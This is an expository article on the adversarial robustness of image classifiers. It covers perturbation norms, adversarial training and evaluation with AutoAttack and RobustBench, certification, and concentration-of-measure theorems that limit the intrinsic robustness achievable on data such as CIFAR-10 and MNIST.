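# Intrinsic robustness of image classifiers and whether the structure of image data can raise it

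## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "truck". The best classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with settings that a training procedure adjusts until the network labels a large set of example pictures correctly. These networks make few mistakes on new pictures of the same kind, but a person who knows the network can usually make it return a wrong label by changing a photograph too slightly for the eye to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and robustness is the ability to keep giving the right label despite such changes.

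*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how data affects robustness, gives the usual road-sign illustration, in which a small perturbation leads a machine to read a stop sign as a speed limit. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), an early account of the problem, reports that the same altered picture often fools several networks that have different designs and were trained on different pictures. This is one reason to wonder whether the pictures themselves are part of the cause.

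### Images as vectors

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high. According to Krizhevsky, one of the dataset's creators, it is stored as 1,024 numbers each for red, green and blue. A picture is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers, or a single point in a space with 3,072 axes, and changing the picture moves the point. Each number runs from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that it runs from 0 to 1.

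How far the point has moved depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation δ, the list of changes to the 3,072 values. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change, however many other values change. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm the attacker may use. The usual budgets on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, and *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted both for the field's main leaderboard. It uses 4/255 in ℓ∞ for the larger photographs of ImageNet.

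Suppose an attacker brightens every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, about 3% of the full range. The perturbation's ℓ∞ norm is 8/255, exactly the ℓ∞ budget, but its ℓ2 norm is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. If the attacker instead changes a single value by 0.5 and leaves the other 3,071 alone, both norms are 0.5, which equals the ℓ2 budget but is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ budget. An ℓ∞ budget allows small changes to every value, while an ℓ2 budget allows larger changes to a few values, so a robustness figure means very little without its norm and budget.

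Changes this small can still greatly alter a classifier's output because there are so many of them. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If the attacker shifts every value by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε × m × n, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 picture at 8/255, that comes to about 96m. This is as much as if 96 typical values had gone from black to full brightness, though each value has moved by only about 3% of its range. Neural networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the effect to carry over.

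A budget makes sense only if every change it allows leaves the correct label the same. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the extreme case of an attacker who may change every value by more than 0.5 and can therefore turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which nobody could label. At the usual budgets the true label should stay the same, and it mostly does, but Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that people also misread some CIFAR-10 pictures attacked at 8/255. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong because even simple detectors spot nearly all the altered pictures. Norm budgets also leave out some changes an attacker might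 make, such as rotating a picture or shifting its colours. They are a convention, but they have the great advantage of being precise enough to prove theorems about.

### Training, attacking and certifying

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered pictures that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget, so a picture doesn't count if even one such perturbation causes an error. Adversarial risk is the remaining share, which is the probability that a random picture has an adversarial example within the budget.

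Adversarial training is the most widely studied way of raising robust accuracy. Ordinary training adjusts the network to lower its loss, a number for how wrong its answers are, on the training pictures as they stand. Adversarial training attacks each picture first and then lowers the loss on the attacked version. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as one problem inside another:

min over θ of the average, over pictures x with labels y, of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

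Here θ stands for the network's settings and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's task, and the outer minimum is the trainer's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the trainer approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD finds the small change to the picture that raises the loss fastest, takes a step in that direction, brings the picture back within the budget if the step exceeded it, and repeats. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used a single such step, and training on the results cut one network's error on attacked handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at larger budgets, a network trained against the single-step attack resisted that attack but had no resistance to PGD.

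Researchers usually measure robust accuracy by running an attack on each test picture and counting the pictures that the classifier still labels correctly. The score depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of clean pictures correctly. With perturbations limited to 8/255, the same network scored 56.1% against the single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. An attack may miss an adversarial example that exists, so the measured score can overstate robust accuracy but never understate it.

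The overstatement has often been large, partly because PGD relies on a gradient that can vanish without the network being any more robust. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, took a published CIFAR-10 network with this property and divided all its output scores by a constant. This left every label unchanged, since the highest score stayed highest, but PGD began to succeed.

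Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the tester doesn't need to tune. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, and one of these uses a loss that does not flatten when the network's logits are rescaled. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 classifiers the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

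RobustBench, the leaderboard that grew out of this work, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual budgets. It also invites adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence, and lists the lower accuracy if one of them reduces it. The leaderboard excludes networks that give zero gradients, make random choices, or solve an optimisation problem each time they label a picture, because these features tend to make attacks fail without making the network much more robust. The randomised network in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) scored 76.63% on CIFAR-10 under a version of AutoAttack for random networks, so its score is not directly comparable with those on the leaderboard.

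In certification, a verifier tries to prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. Doing so exactly is NP-hard (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*), so the running time can increase sharply as networks grow. Many verifiers therefore use bounds instead. Interval bound propagation, one of the simplest methods, replaces each pixel value with the range it could take under attack and carries the ranges through the network layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the right label is higher than the highest possible score for every other label, the picture is provably safe. Another method, randomised smoothing, has the network label many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. A large enough majority guarantees, up to a small stated chance of error, that the answer stays the same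 within a certain ℓ2 distance of the picture.

If the proof is sound, a certified figure can understate robust accuracy but not overstate it. For example, a network might make two copies of a value between 0 and 1 and subtract one from the other. The answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. Such overestimates accumulate over many layers, so the verifier fails to certify some pictures that are safe. Jung and Szyller (2026) point out in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that one counterexample inside the certified distance refutes a certificate, whereas a tested figure of, say, 70% already allows for failures.

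An attack and a verifier together give a range for a network's robust accuracy. If, out of 1,000 test pictures, the attack finds a wrong answer for 300 and the verifier proves 500 safe, robust accuracy on those pictures is between 50% and 70%, depending on the 200 left undecided. The range is often wide, because adversarially trained networks are hard to verify and networks built for verification usually have lower clean accuracy. The certified lower bound is more useful for judging what the data allows. If even one network has a certified accuracy of 50%, then 50% robust accuracy is possible on those pictures, but a score of 70% under attack doesn't show that 70% is possible.

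### The error region and its expansion

Theorems about the limits of robustness mostly concern the error region, the set of all inputs that a classifier labels wrongly, rather than the details of networks. The ε-expansion of a region is the region itself together with every point within distance ε of it. An attacker who can move a picture by a distance of at most ε succeeds exactly when the picture lies in the ε-expansion of the error region. The adversarial risk is therefore the probability of the expanded region, just as the ordinary error rate is the probability of the error region itself. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) builds on this definition.

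A one-dimensional example shows how adversarial risk can exceed the ordinary error rate. Inputs are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 10, and the correct label is "dark" below 5 and "light" above it. A classifier puts its boundary at 5.2, so its error region runs from 5 to 5.2 and its error rate is 2%. If an attacker can move each input by up to 0.3, the inputs that are in the error region or can be moved into it run from 4.7 to 5.5, so the adversarial risk is 8%.

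Even with the same budget and an error rate still at 2%, the risk depends on where the mistakes lie among the data. If they all lie at the left end, from 0 to 0.2, the region can expand in only one direction and the risk falls to 5%. If they lie in ten slivers of width 0.02, spaced evenly along the line, each sliver grows to 0.62 and the risk rises to 62%. In 3,072 dimensions, there are vastly more ways for mistakes to lie close to all the data.

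This definition counts an attack as successful when the classifier's answer differs from the true label of the altered input. Benchmarks such as RobustBench instead compare the answer with the label of the original picture. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, note that the two definitions agree as long as small perturbations don't change the true label. They differ near a real boundary between classes. In the line example, a perfect classifier with its boundary at 5 has no error region, so it has no adversarial risk under the first definition. Under the benchmark definition its risk is 6%, because the attacker can push any input between 4.7 and 5.3 across the boundary. The first definition also assumes that every input has one true label, which may not be true of a blurred photograph that could show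 a cat or a dog.

### The data manifold

Real pictures are spread unevenly through pixel space, and choosing the 3,072 values at random almost always produces coloured static. Many researchers assume that natural images lie on or near a data manifold, a surface of far fewer dimensions curving through pixel space. For example, in photographs of one toy truck on a turntable under a lamp that slides up and down, the truck's angle and the lamp's height determine every pixel value. The ambient dimension of these photographs, the number of pixel values, is 3,072, while their intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways they can vary, is 2. Nobody knows exactly what the intrinsic dimension is for a whole class of photographs, and a smooth surface is an idealisation.

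The assumption matters for robustness because an attacker can leave the surface. A perturbation may use any of the 3,072 directions, including those in which natural pictures never vary. A classifier might therefore label every natural picture correctly and still be wrong throughout a region just off the surface. Errors there do not lower clean accuracy, because the region contains no natural pictures, but its expansion may contain many of them. A network that ignored the extra directions would avoid this problem, so low intrinsic dimension could help robustness as well as harm it. Xiong and colleagues report that the studies they survey generally find high-dimensional data worse for robustness, and they list reducing the dimension as one remedy.

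Years of work on defences have narrowed the gap between clean and robust accuracy without closing it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 RobustBench networks, and the most robust of them on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Better classifiers may exist that training has not yet found. Alternatively, natural images may be distributed in pixel space so that any classifier that makes a few mistakes must also misclassify small perturbations of a large share of images, in which case no defence could close the gap.

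## What intrinsic robustness means and what could raise it

Whether better training could close the gap depends on the highest robust accuracy that any classifier could reach on the same images. Mahloujifar and colleagues called this intrinsic robustness and defined it as

Rob_ε(F, c) = 1 − inf over f in F of AdvRisk_ε(f, c)

In this formula, c is the function that gives every input its true label, f is a classifier, and F is the family of classifiers being considered. AdvRisk_ε(f, c) is the adversarial risk, the probability that a random input x has some x′ within distance ε for which f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The infimum (inf) is the lowest adversarial risk in the family, or the value the risks approach if no classifier attains it.

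### The ingredients of the definition

Suppose again that inputs are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 10 and that the true label changes from "dark" to "light" at 5. The budget is 0.3, and F contains every classifier with an error rate of at least 2%, so each classifier's error region has a total length of at least 0.2. A region of length 0.2 expands least at one end of the line, where it can grow in only one direction, to a length of 0.5. The lowest possible adversarial risk is therefore 5%, and intrinsic robustness is 95%.

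Changing any ingredient can change this figure. With a budget of 0.6, the same error region grows to 0.8 and the limit falls to 92%. If 2% of the inputs lay in a separate cluster far from the rest, a classifier could make all its mistakes there, out of reach of every other input, and the limit would be 98%. The norm makes no difference on a line, but in pixel space it determines which changes fit within the budget. CIFAR-10 therefore has one limit for ℓ2 perturbations of 0.5 and another for ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255. Adding classifiers to the family can raise the limit but never lower it, because there are more candidates for the best one. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) concluded that its title question is ill-posed. Every classification problem has some limit, but it depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how perturbations are measured.

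The definition of intrinsic robustness does not depend on computational limits. An adversarial example counts even if no attacker could find it in practice, and the best classifier in the family sets the limit even if no training procedure could produce it. Mahloujifar and colleagues warn that finding such a classifier might be infeasible, or much harder than showing that it could exist.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

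Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguished three definitions of a successful attack: error-region, corrupted-instance (the one benchmarks use) and prediction-change. The table gives the adversarial risk under each definition for two classifiers on the line, with a budget of 0.3. One puts its boundary at 6, so it mislabels everything from 5 to 6, and the other is perfect.

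| Definition | The attack succeeds if | Boundary at 6 | Perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′): the answer is wrong for the altered input | 16% | 0% |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x): the answer is wrong for the original input | 13% | 6% |
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x): the answer has changed | 6% | 6% |

With the classifier's boundary at 6, an attacker can reach the error region from any input between 4.7 and 6.3, which is 16% of inputs. The corrupted-instance definition excludes the inputs between 4.7 and 5. The attacker can push them past 5, where the true label becomes "light", but the classifier still answers "dark", which was right for the original input. The prediction-change definition counts only inputs within 0.3 of the classifier's boundary, so it leaves out those between 5 and 5.7, which the classifier already gets wrong.

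If small perturbations leave the true label unchanged and the classifier labels every unaltered input correctly, the prediction-change definition agrees with the other two. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, note that these conditions nearly hold for accurate classifiers and small perturbations, so the three definitions usually give similar results.

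The definitions can differ widely when an attacker can change the true label. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that output "yes" for a string of random bits only if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule requires 10 particular bits to be 1, and a learned rule requires those 10 and another 90. Both rules output "no" for almost every string. Changing the learned rule's output takes about 50 flipped bits on average, which makes the rule look very robust. Making it wrong takes only about five, because once the 10 bits are all 1, the correct output is "yes" and the learned rule still outputs "no". Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition because, under it, a successful attack always makes the classifier wrong about the altered input.

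### Why the family excludes perfect classifiers

Under the error-region definition, a perfect classifier has no adversarial risk, so if F contained one, intrinsic robustness would be 100% for any data. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore restricted F to classifiers with an error rate of at least α, a family usually written F_α. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021), researchers set α to a small constant that reflects the error rates of the best existing classifiers. The resulting limit is the highest robust accuracy possible for a classifier with an error rate of at least α, so it doesn't apply to more accurate classifiers.

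Lowering α adds more accurate classifiers to the family, so the limit rises or stays the same. On the line with a budget of 0.3, the limit is 97% minus α, which is 92% for α = 5% and 96% for α = 1%. It stays below 97% for every positive α because an attacker can move nearby inputs into even a tiny error region, and it jumps to 100% at α = 0.

The effect can be much larger, for example when the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in every direction) and the ℓ2 budget is one standard deviation. The limit is then 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + 1), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. This is about 61% for α = 10%, 74% for 5%, 91% for 1% and 98% for 0.1%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) built on the same formula in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* to bound the limit for the output of a generative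 model, a network that turns Gaussian noise into images.

If the family is restricted by error rate alone, the true labels don't affect the limit on robustness. For any region with probability at least α, F_α contains a classifier that is wrong exactly there, so finding the best classifier amounts to finding which of these regions has the smallest probability after expansion. That smallest probability is the concentration function. Zhang and Evans object that someone could relabel every photograph in a dataset without changing this limit, although learning to classify the photographs robustly would become a different task.

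They also object that the most robust classifier in F_α may be one that no sensible training procedure would produce. In their example, each of two classes forms a Gaussian cloud, and the region that expands least lies on the far side of one cloud. The inputs there are the easiest to classify, and a trained classifier would be more likely to err between the clouds. Similarly, on the line, the most robust classifier with a 2% error rate misclassifies only the very darkest or the very lightest inputs. The limit for F_α may therefore be far above the limit for classifiers that anyone could train.

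The corrupted-instance definition needs no α, because even a perfect classifier has positive risk if the classes lie close together. Dai, Ding and colleagues used this definition in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss* (2023) to define a limit over all classifiers. This limit does depend on the labels, because it depends on which images of different classes lie near each other.

### Three meanings of "improve"

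The claim that structure in images improves intrinsic robustness can mean three different things. It may mean only that an estimate of the limit has become less pessimistic. The theorems that predict low limits make assumptions about how the data is distributed, and Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody knew how far real images satisfy them. For example, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues weakens as the images of a class are packed into a smaller part of pixel space. If natural images are packed this way, more robustness is possible than a theorem about evenly spread data would suggest. The true limit is still the same, because the images always had this property.

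The claim may instead be about attained robustness. A training method that exploits the data manifold might produce a classifier with 80% robust accuracy where earlier ones reached 70%, without changing the limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that the limit for F_α is the same whether or not the attacker may leave the manifold. Correcting all the off-manifold answers of any classifier in F_α doesn't change its error rate, because natural images all lie on the manifold. The corrected classifier therefore remains in F_α, but it has no off-manifold mistakes for an attacker to exploit. So off-manifold errors can't explain why the limit is low, though they can explain why a trained network falls short of it.

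Finally, the limit itself may rise because part of the problem has changed. Better clean accuracy permits a lower α, a weaker attacker has a smaller set of perturbations, and a classifier that may decline to answer faces a different task. Changing the data can also change the limit, sometimes for trivial reasons. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that the limit for the enlarged digits at an ℓ2 budget of bε equals the limit for the originals at ε. Doubling the width and height at a fixed budget is therefore equivalent to halving the budget on the originals, so intrinsic robustness rises or stays the same even though the enlarged images contain no new information.

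### Whether a defence can exceed the limit

Many defences use a purifier, a program that tries to remove the attacker's changes from a picture before the classifier labels it. The argument that no purifier can overcome a limit on classifiers has four premises.

1. A purifier g turns a picture into another picture, and a classifier f turns a picture into a label. Together they turn a picture into a label, so the combination f(g(x)) is itself a classifier.
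2. The attacker alters the picture before purification, and the budget applies to that alteration.
3. The combination belongs to the family F.
4. Intrinsic robustness is the highest robust accuracy in F.

The combination's robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed the intrinsic robustness of F, even if the purifier models the data manifold perfectly. A purifier may still be very useful, since it can bring attained robustness closer to this limit.

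The argument also applies to feature squeezing, which simplifies a picture, for example by JPEG compression, before classifying it. If the attacker alters the original pixels, the squeezer and classifier together are another classifier on those pixels, so the bounds from Shafahi and colleagues cover them too. They list squeezing among the possible ways to escape these bounds, but it changes the limit only if the attacker's budget applies to the simplified picture.

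### More accurate, randomised and abstaining classifiers

The third premise can fail when the family is narrow. If F contains only linear classifiers, a purifier followed by a linear classifier is usually not linear, so it may exceed the limit for F. A defence leaves F_α if it makes too few mistakes on clean images. Suppose α is 5% and a purifier reduces the error rate to 3%. The combination may exceed the limit for α = 5%, but not the limit for α = 3%. Under a theorem that Mahloujifar and colleagues use, every classifier has a bound set by its own error rate, so lowering clean error makes more robustness possible. The most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has an error rate of 6.4% on clean images, so a limit calculated for α = 1% may overstate how far its robustness could rise without a gain in clean accuracy.

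Some purifiers add random noise, which makes the combination a randomised classifier that can give the same picture different labels on different runs. Its adversarial risk is the highest probability of error that an attacker can cause on each picture without knowing the random draw, averaged over pictures. If F contains only deterministic classifiers, the first premise no longer implies that the combination is in F. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) argues that for any deterministic defence, some random mixture of classifiers has better worst-case guarantees.

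*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) showed that, under the corrupted-instance definition, this advantage disappears when there are two classes and F contains all classifiers. Let p(x) be the probability that a randomised classifier answers "light". Each threshold t between 0 and 1 gives a deterministic classifier that answers "light" whenever p(x) exceeds t. If an attacker can push p(x) down to 0.7 on a light picture, the randomised classifier errs with probability 0.3, and the same attack fools the 30% of deterministic classifiers whose threshold is 0.7 or more. Averaged over all thresholds, the deterministic classifiers have the same adversarial risk as the randomised one, so at least one of them does as well or better.

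Randomness can help when the classifier must come from a smaller family. In one example from the same paper, the best linear classifier has an adversarial risk of 1/3, while choosing between two linear classifiers by coin toss gives a risk of 1/4. Randomness helps here because some perturbations that fool one of the two classifiers do not fool the other.

With more than two classes, randomness can help even when F contains all classifiers. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five equally likely inputs, each of a different class, arranged in a ring. An attacker can alter any two neighbours to make them identical. A deterministic classifier must give the shared version a single label, so it can protect at most one input in each neighbouring pair and at most two of the five overall,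 which limits its robust accuracy to 2/5. A randomised classifier can toss a coin between the two possible labels and reach 1/2. In other constructions, the gap between the best randomised and deterministic classifiers comes close to 1/2. However, Dai and colleagues expect little difference between the two on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at small budgets. The benefit of randomness assumes that the attacker gets only one try. With ten independent tries against a fair coin, an attacker succeeds at least once 99.9% of the time.

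The restriction to error rates of at least α creates another exception. Consider a randomised classifier that, at every input, gives the right answer with probability 1 − α and a wrong one with probability α. No perturbation can increase its chance of error, so its robust accuracy is 1 − α. On the line with α = 2% and a budget of 0.3, that is 98%, above the limit of 95% for deterministic classifiers. A limit for F_α therefore doesn't automatically apply to randomised defences. If F includes randomised classifiers, the argument about purifiers holds again, but the limit may be higher.

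Letting a classifier answer "don't know" makes the task easier and may raise the limit, but only if refusing an altered picture counts as a success. If it counts as a failure, "don't know" is one more wrong label and the argument holds. Shafahi and colleagues point out that an attacker could still make such a classifier less useful by causing it to refuse many pictures.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) showed a limit on how much robustness a classifier can gain by abstaining. Suppose a classifier labels an original picture correctly, and either refuses or correctly labels every version altered by at most ε. An ordinary classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2 can then be built from it. Given an altered picture, the ordinary classifier searches everything within ε/2 for a picture that the abstaining classifier accepts, and returns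 that picture's label. The search always succeeds because the original is within range, and the label is correct because any picture it finds is within ε of the original. Robust accuracy with abstention at 8/255 therefore cannot exceed the limit for ordinary classifiers at 4/255, if the family contains all classifiers. The search would be far too slow to use, but the limit still holds in principle. Tramèr applied this reasoning to 14 published methods for detecting adversarial examples, and found that the results reported for 12 of them implied an ordinary classifier far more robust than any then known.

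## Theorems that make adversarial examples unavoidable

In 2018 several groups proved that, for certain distributions of inputs, even the best classifier must have adversarial examples close to almost every input. Their proofs don't depend on how the classifier works. They use only geometry, chiefly how large the ε-expansion of a set of inputs must be. Each proof also relies on an assumption about how the data is distributed, which real images may not satisfy.

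### The concentration function

Mahloujifar and colleagues define the concentration function of a distribution μ as

h(μ, α, ε) = inf { μ(E_ε) : μ(E) ≥ α }

Here μ(E) is the probability of a set E, and E_ε is its ε-expansion. For the uniform distribution on [0, 10], h(μ, 2%, 0.3) is 5%.

This function determines intrinsic robustness. Any classifier in F_α has an error region E with probability at least α, so its adversarial risk, μ(E_ε), is at least h. Since every set with probability at least α is the error region of some classifier in F_α, the infimum of the risks in the family is exactly h, and therefore

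Rob_ε(F_α, c) = 1 − h(μ, α, ε)

Prescott and colleagues credit this result to Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*.

### Gaussian data and the number of dimensions

For most distributions nobody can calculate h, but the standard Gaussian is an exception. In the 1970s Sudakov and Tsirelson, and independently Borell, proved that among all sets with the same Gaussian probability, a half-space expands least in ℓ2 distance. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. If it has probability α, its boundary lies at Φ⁻¹(α) standard deviations along some direction, and expansion moves the boundary by ε. This gives

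h = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε)

A classifier with a 1% error rate therefore has at least the following adversarial risk. The last two columns compare the budget with the length of a typical input, which is about √n in n dimensions because each coordinate contributes about 1 to the squared length.

| Budget ε | Lowest possible risk | Share of input length, 3,072 dimensions | Share of input length, 30 dimensions |
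|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.8% | 18% |
| 2.33 | 50% | 4.2% | 43% |
| 4.65 | 99% | 8.4% | 85% |

The formula for h doesn't contain n, so high dimension matters only because inputs get longer while the perturbation needed to defeat the classifier stays the same size. In 3,072 dimensions, an attacker can cause an error on 99% of inputs by changing each by about 8% of its length. If the data fills only 30 of those dimensions, the attacker must change each input by about 85% of its length, which is a large perturbation. The attacker may still change inputs along the other 3,042 directions, but the best classifier ignores them.

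Data that varies much more in some directions than in others also weakens the bound. Prescott and colleagues proved that for any Gaussian and the ℓ2 norm, the budget in the formula must be divided by the standard deviation in the direction where the data varies most. The best place for the errors is at one end of that direction.

Brightness shows how much this could matter for photographs. Suppose the average brightness of CIFAR-10 pictures follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a classifier mislabels only the darkest 1%. Darkening every value by t moves a picture t × √3,072 in ℓ2 distance, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can lower the average brightness by only 0.009, which raises the adversarial risk from 1% to about 1.3%. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can lower it by 0.031, which raises the risk to about 2.2%. These figures hold however the pictures vary in other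 respects, so a single direction with a wide spread is enough to allow a robust classifier.

### From a small error rate to near-certain failure

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody showed that any strongly concentrated distribution behaves much like the Gaussian. They start from sets with probability at least one half. Let a(b) be the largest probability that can remain outside such a set after it expands by b. For the standard Gaussian, a(b) is 1 − Φ(b), so a(2.33) is about 1%. Their theorem has two parts:

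- If a classifier's error rate is greater than a(b₁), its adversarial risk at budget b₁ is above one half.
- At budget b₁ + b₂, its adversarial risk is at least 1 − a(b₂).

The first part follows by contradiction. Suppose the risk at budget b₁ is at most one half. Then the safe inputs, which lie more than b₁ from every error, have probability at least one half, so expanding them by b₁ leaves out a region of probability at most a(b₁). The error region has a higher probability than that, so some error must lie within b₁ of a safe input, which contradicts the definition of a safe input. For the second part, the inputs within b₁ of an error have probability above one half, so expanding them by a further b₂ leaves out a region of probability at most a(b₂). For the Gaussian, b₁ and b₂ are each about 2.33 and add up to the 4.65 in the table.

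Many high-dimensional spaces are concentrated in this way. In a normal Lévy family, a(b) is at most k₁ exp(−k₂b²n), where k₁ and k₂ are constants and distances are scaled so that typical ones are about 1. The budget needed to turn a fixed error rate into near-certain failure then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Mahloujifar and colleagues give the examples of spheres, balls and cubes with evenly spread data, and of random permutations.

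Mahloujifar and colleagues' list of Lévy families includes any distribution whose coordinates are independent, if the attacker's budget is the number of coordinates changed. If the 3,072 values of a picture were independent, whatever distribution each one followed, an inequality due to Talagrand would imply that an attacker could make any classifier with a 1% error rate misclassify 99% of pictures by changing at most 169 values in each. The values in photographs are not independent, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Mahloujifar and colleagues thought that natural probability spaces were more likely than not to be Lévy families, but left open whether images are concentrated.

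### Errors on a sphere

Almost every input can be close to a misclassified one, even when the classes are far apart. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied inputs spread evenly over two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. Each input is labelled by the sphere it is on. A perfect classifier only has to check whether an input is more than 1.15 from the centre, and no perturbation smaller than 0.15 can fool it.

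An imperfect classifier is much less robust. Gilmer and colleagues proved that if its accuracy on the inner sphere is p, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. The proof uses a known theorem that, among all error regions of a given size, a round cap lies farthest from the other points on average. On a circle, a cap with 1% of the circumference reaches only 1.8 degrees to either side of its centre. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, so a cap with 1% of the surface extends from the pole to within about 0.10 of the equator, and almost every point is near the cap. Doubling the average distance to an error would require reducing the error rate from 1% to about one in 600,000.

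Gilmer and colleagues also trained networks on this problem in 500 dimensions. One was trained on 50 million points and made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack that moved points only along the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. These errors lay on the data manifold, which contradicts the idea that adversarial examples must lie off it. Across 60 networks of three designs, the distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum for each network's error rate.

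A simpler network, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned to separate the spheres perfectly when it had unlimited training data. With a million examples, it made no errors in random testing but still had adversarial examples. When Gilmer and colleagues started the same network from a perfect solution and kept training it, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps, even as its average loss fell.

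Images may violate the assumption that the data spreads equally in every direction. Gilmer and colleagues checked this on MNIST with a half-space at one end of a direction in which the digits vary most. The half-space contained 1% of the digits, and the average ℓ2 distance from a digit to it was 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had an average distance to the nearest error of only 1.3, so the geometry of MNIST seems to leave plenty of room for more robust classifiers with the same error rate. The distance depends heavily on the direction chosen. Another half-space, along a direction in which the digits hardly vary, contained only 0.01% of them but lay at an average distance of just 0.084.

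### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made an assumption closer to real images. They supposed that a generative model g produces each image from a latent vector, a list of d random numbers that follow a standard Gaussian. They also supposed that g is smooth. In the simplest version, moving the latent vector by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt, for some constant L. If no class contains more than half of the images, then for any classifier, the share of images whose predicted label can change within a distance η is at least

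1 − √(π/2) × exp(−η²/(2L²))

To prove this, Fawzi and colleagues gave each latent vector the label that the classifier assigns to the image g generates from it. For each class, the latent vectors with any other label have total probability at least one half. By the Gaussian theorem, almost every latent vector is therefore within a few units of one with a different label. Since g is smooth, latent vectors that are close together generate images that are close together.

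At η = 2L the formula gives 83%. If the images are scaled to match the average length of the latent vectors, their typical length is about √d. With L = 1, a perturbation of size 2L is then about a fifth of an image's length when d is 100, but only 2% when d is 10,000. The bound rises with the number of classes. At η = L, an attacker can change the predicted label for at least 68% of images with two equally common classes, and at least 89% with ten.

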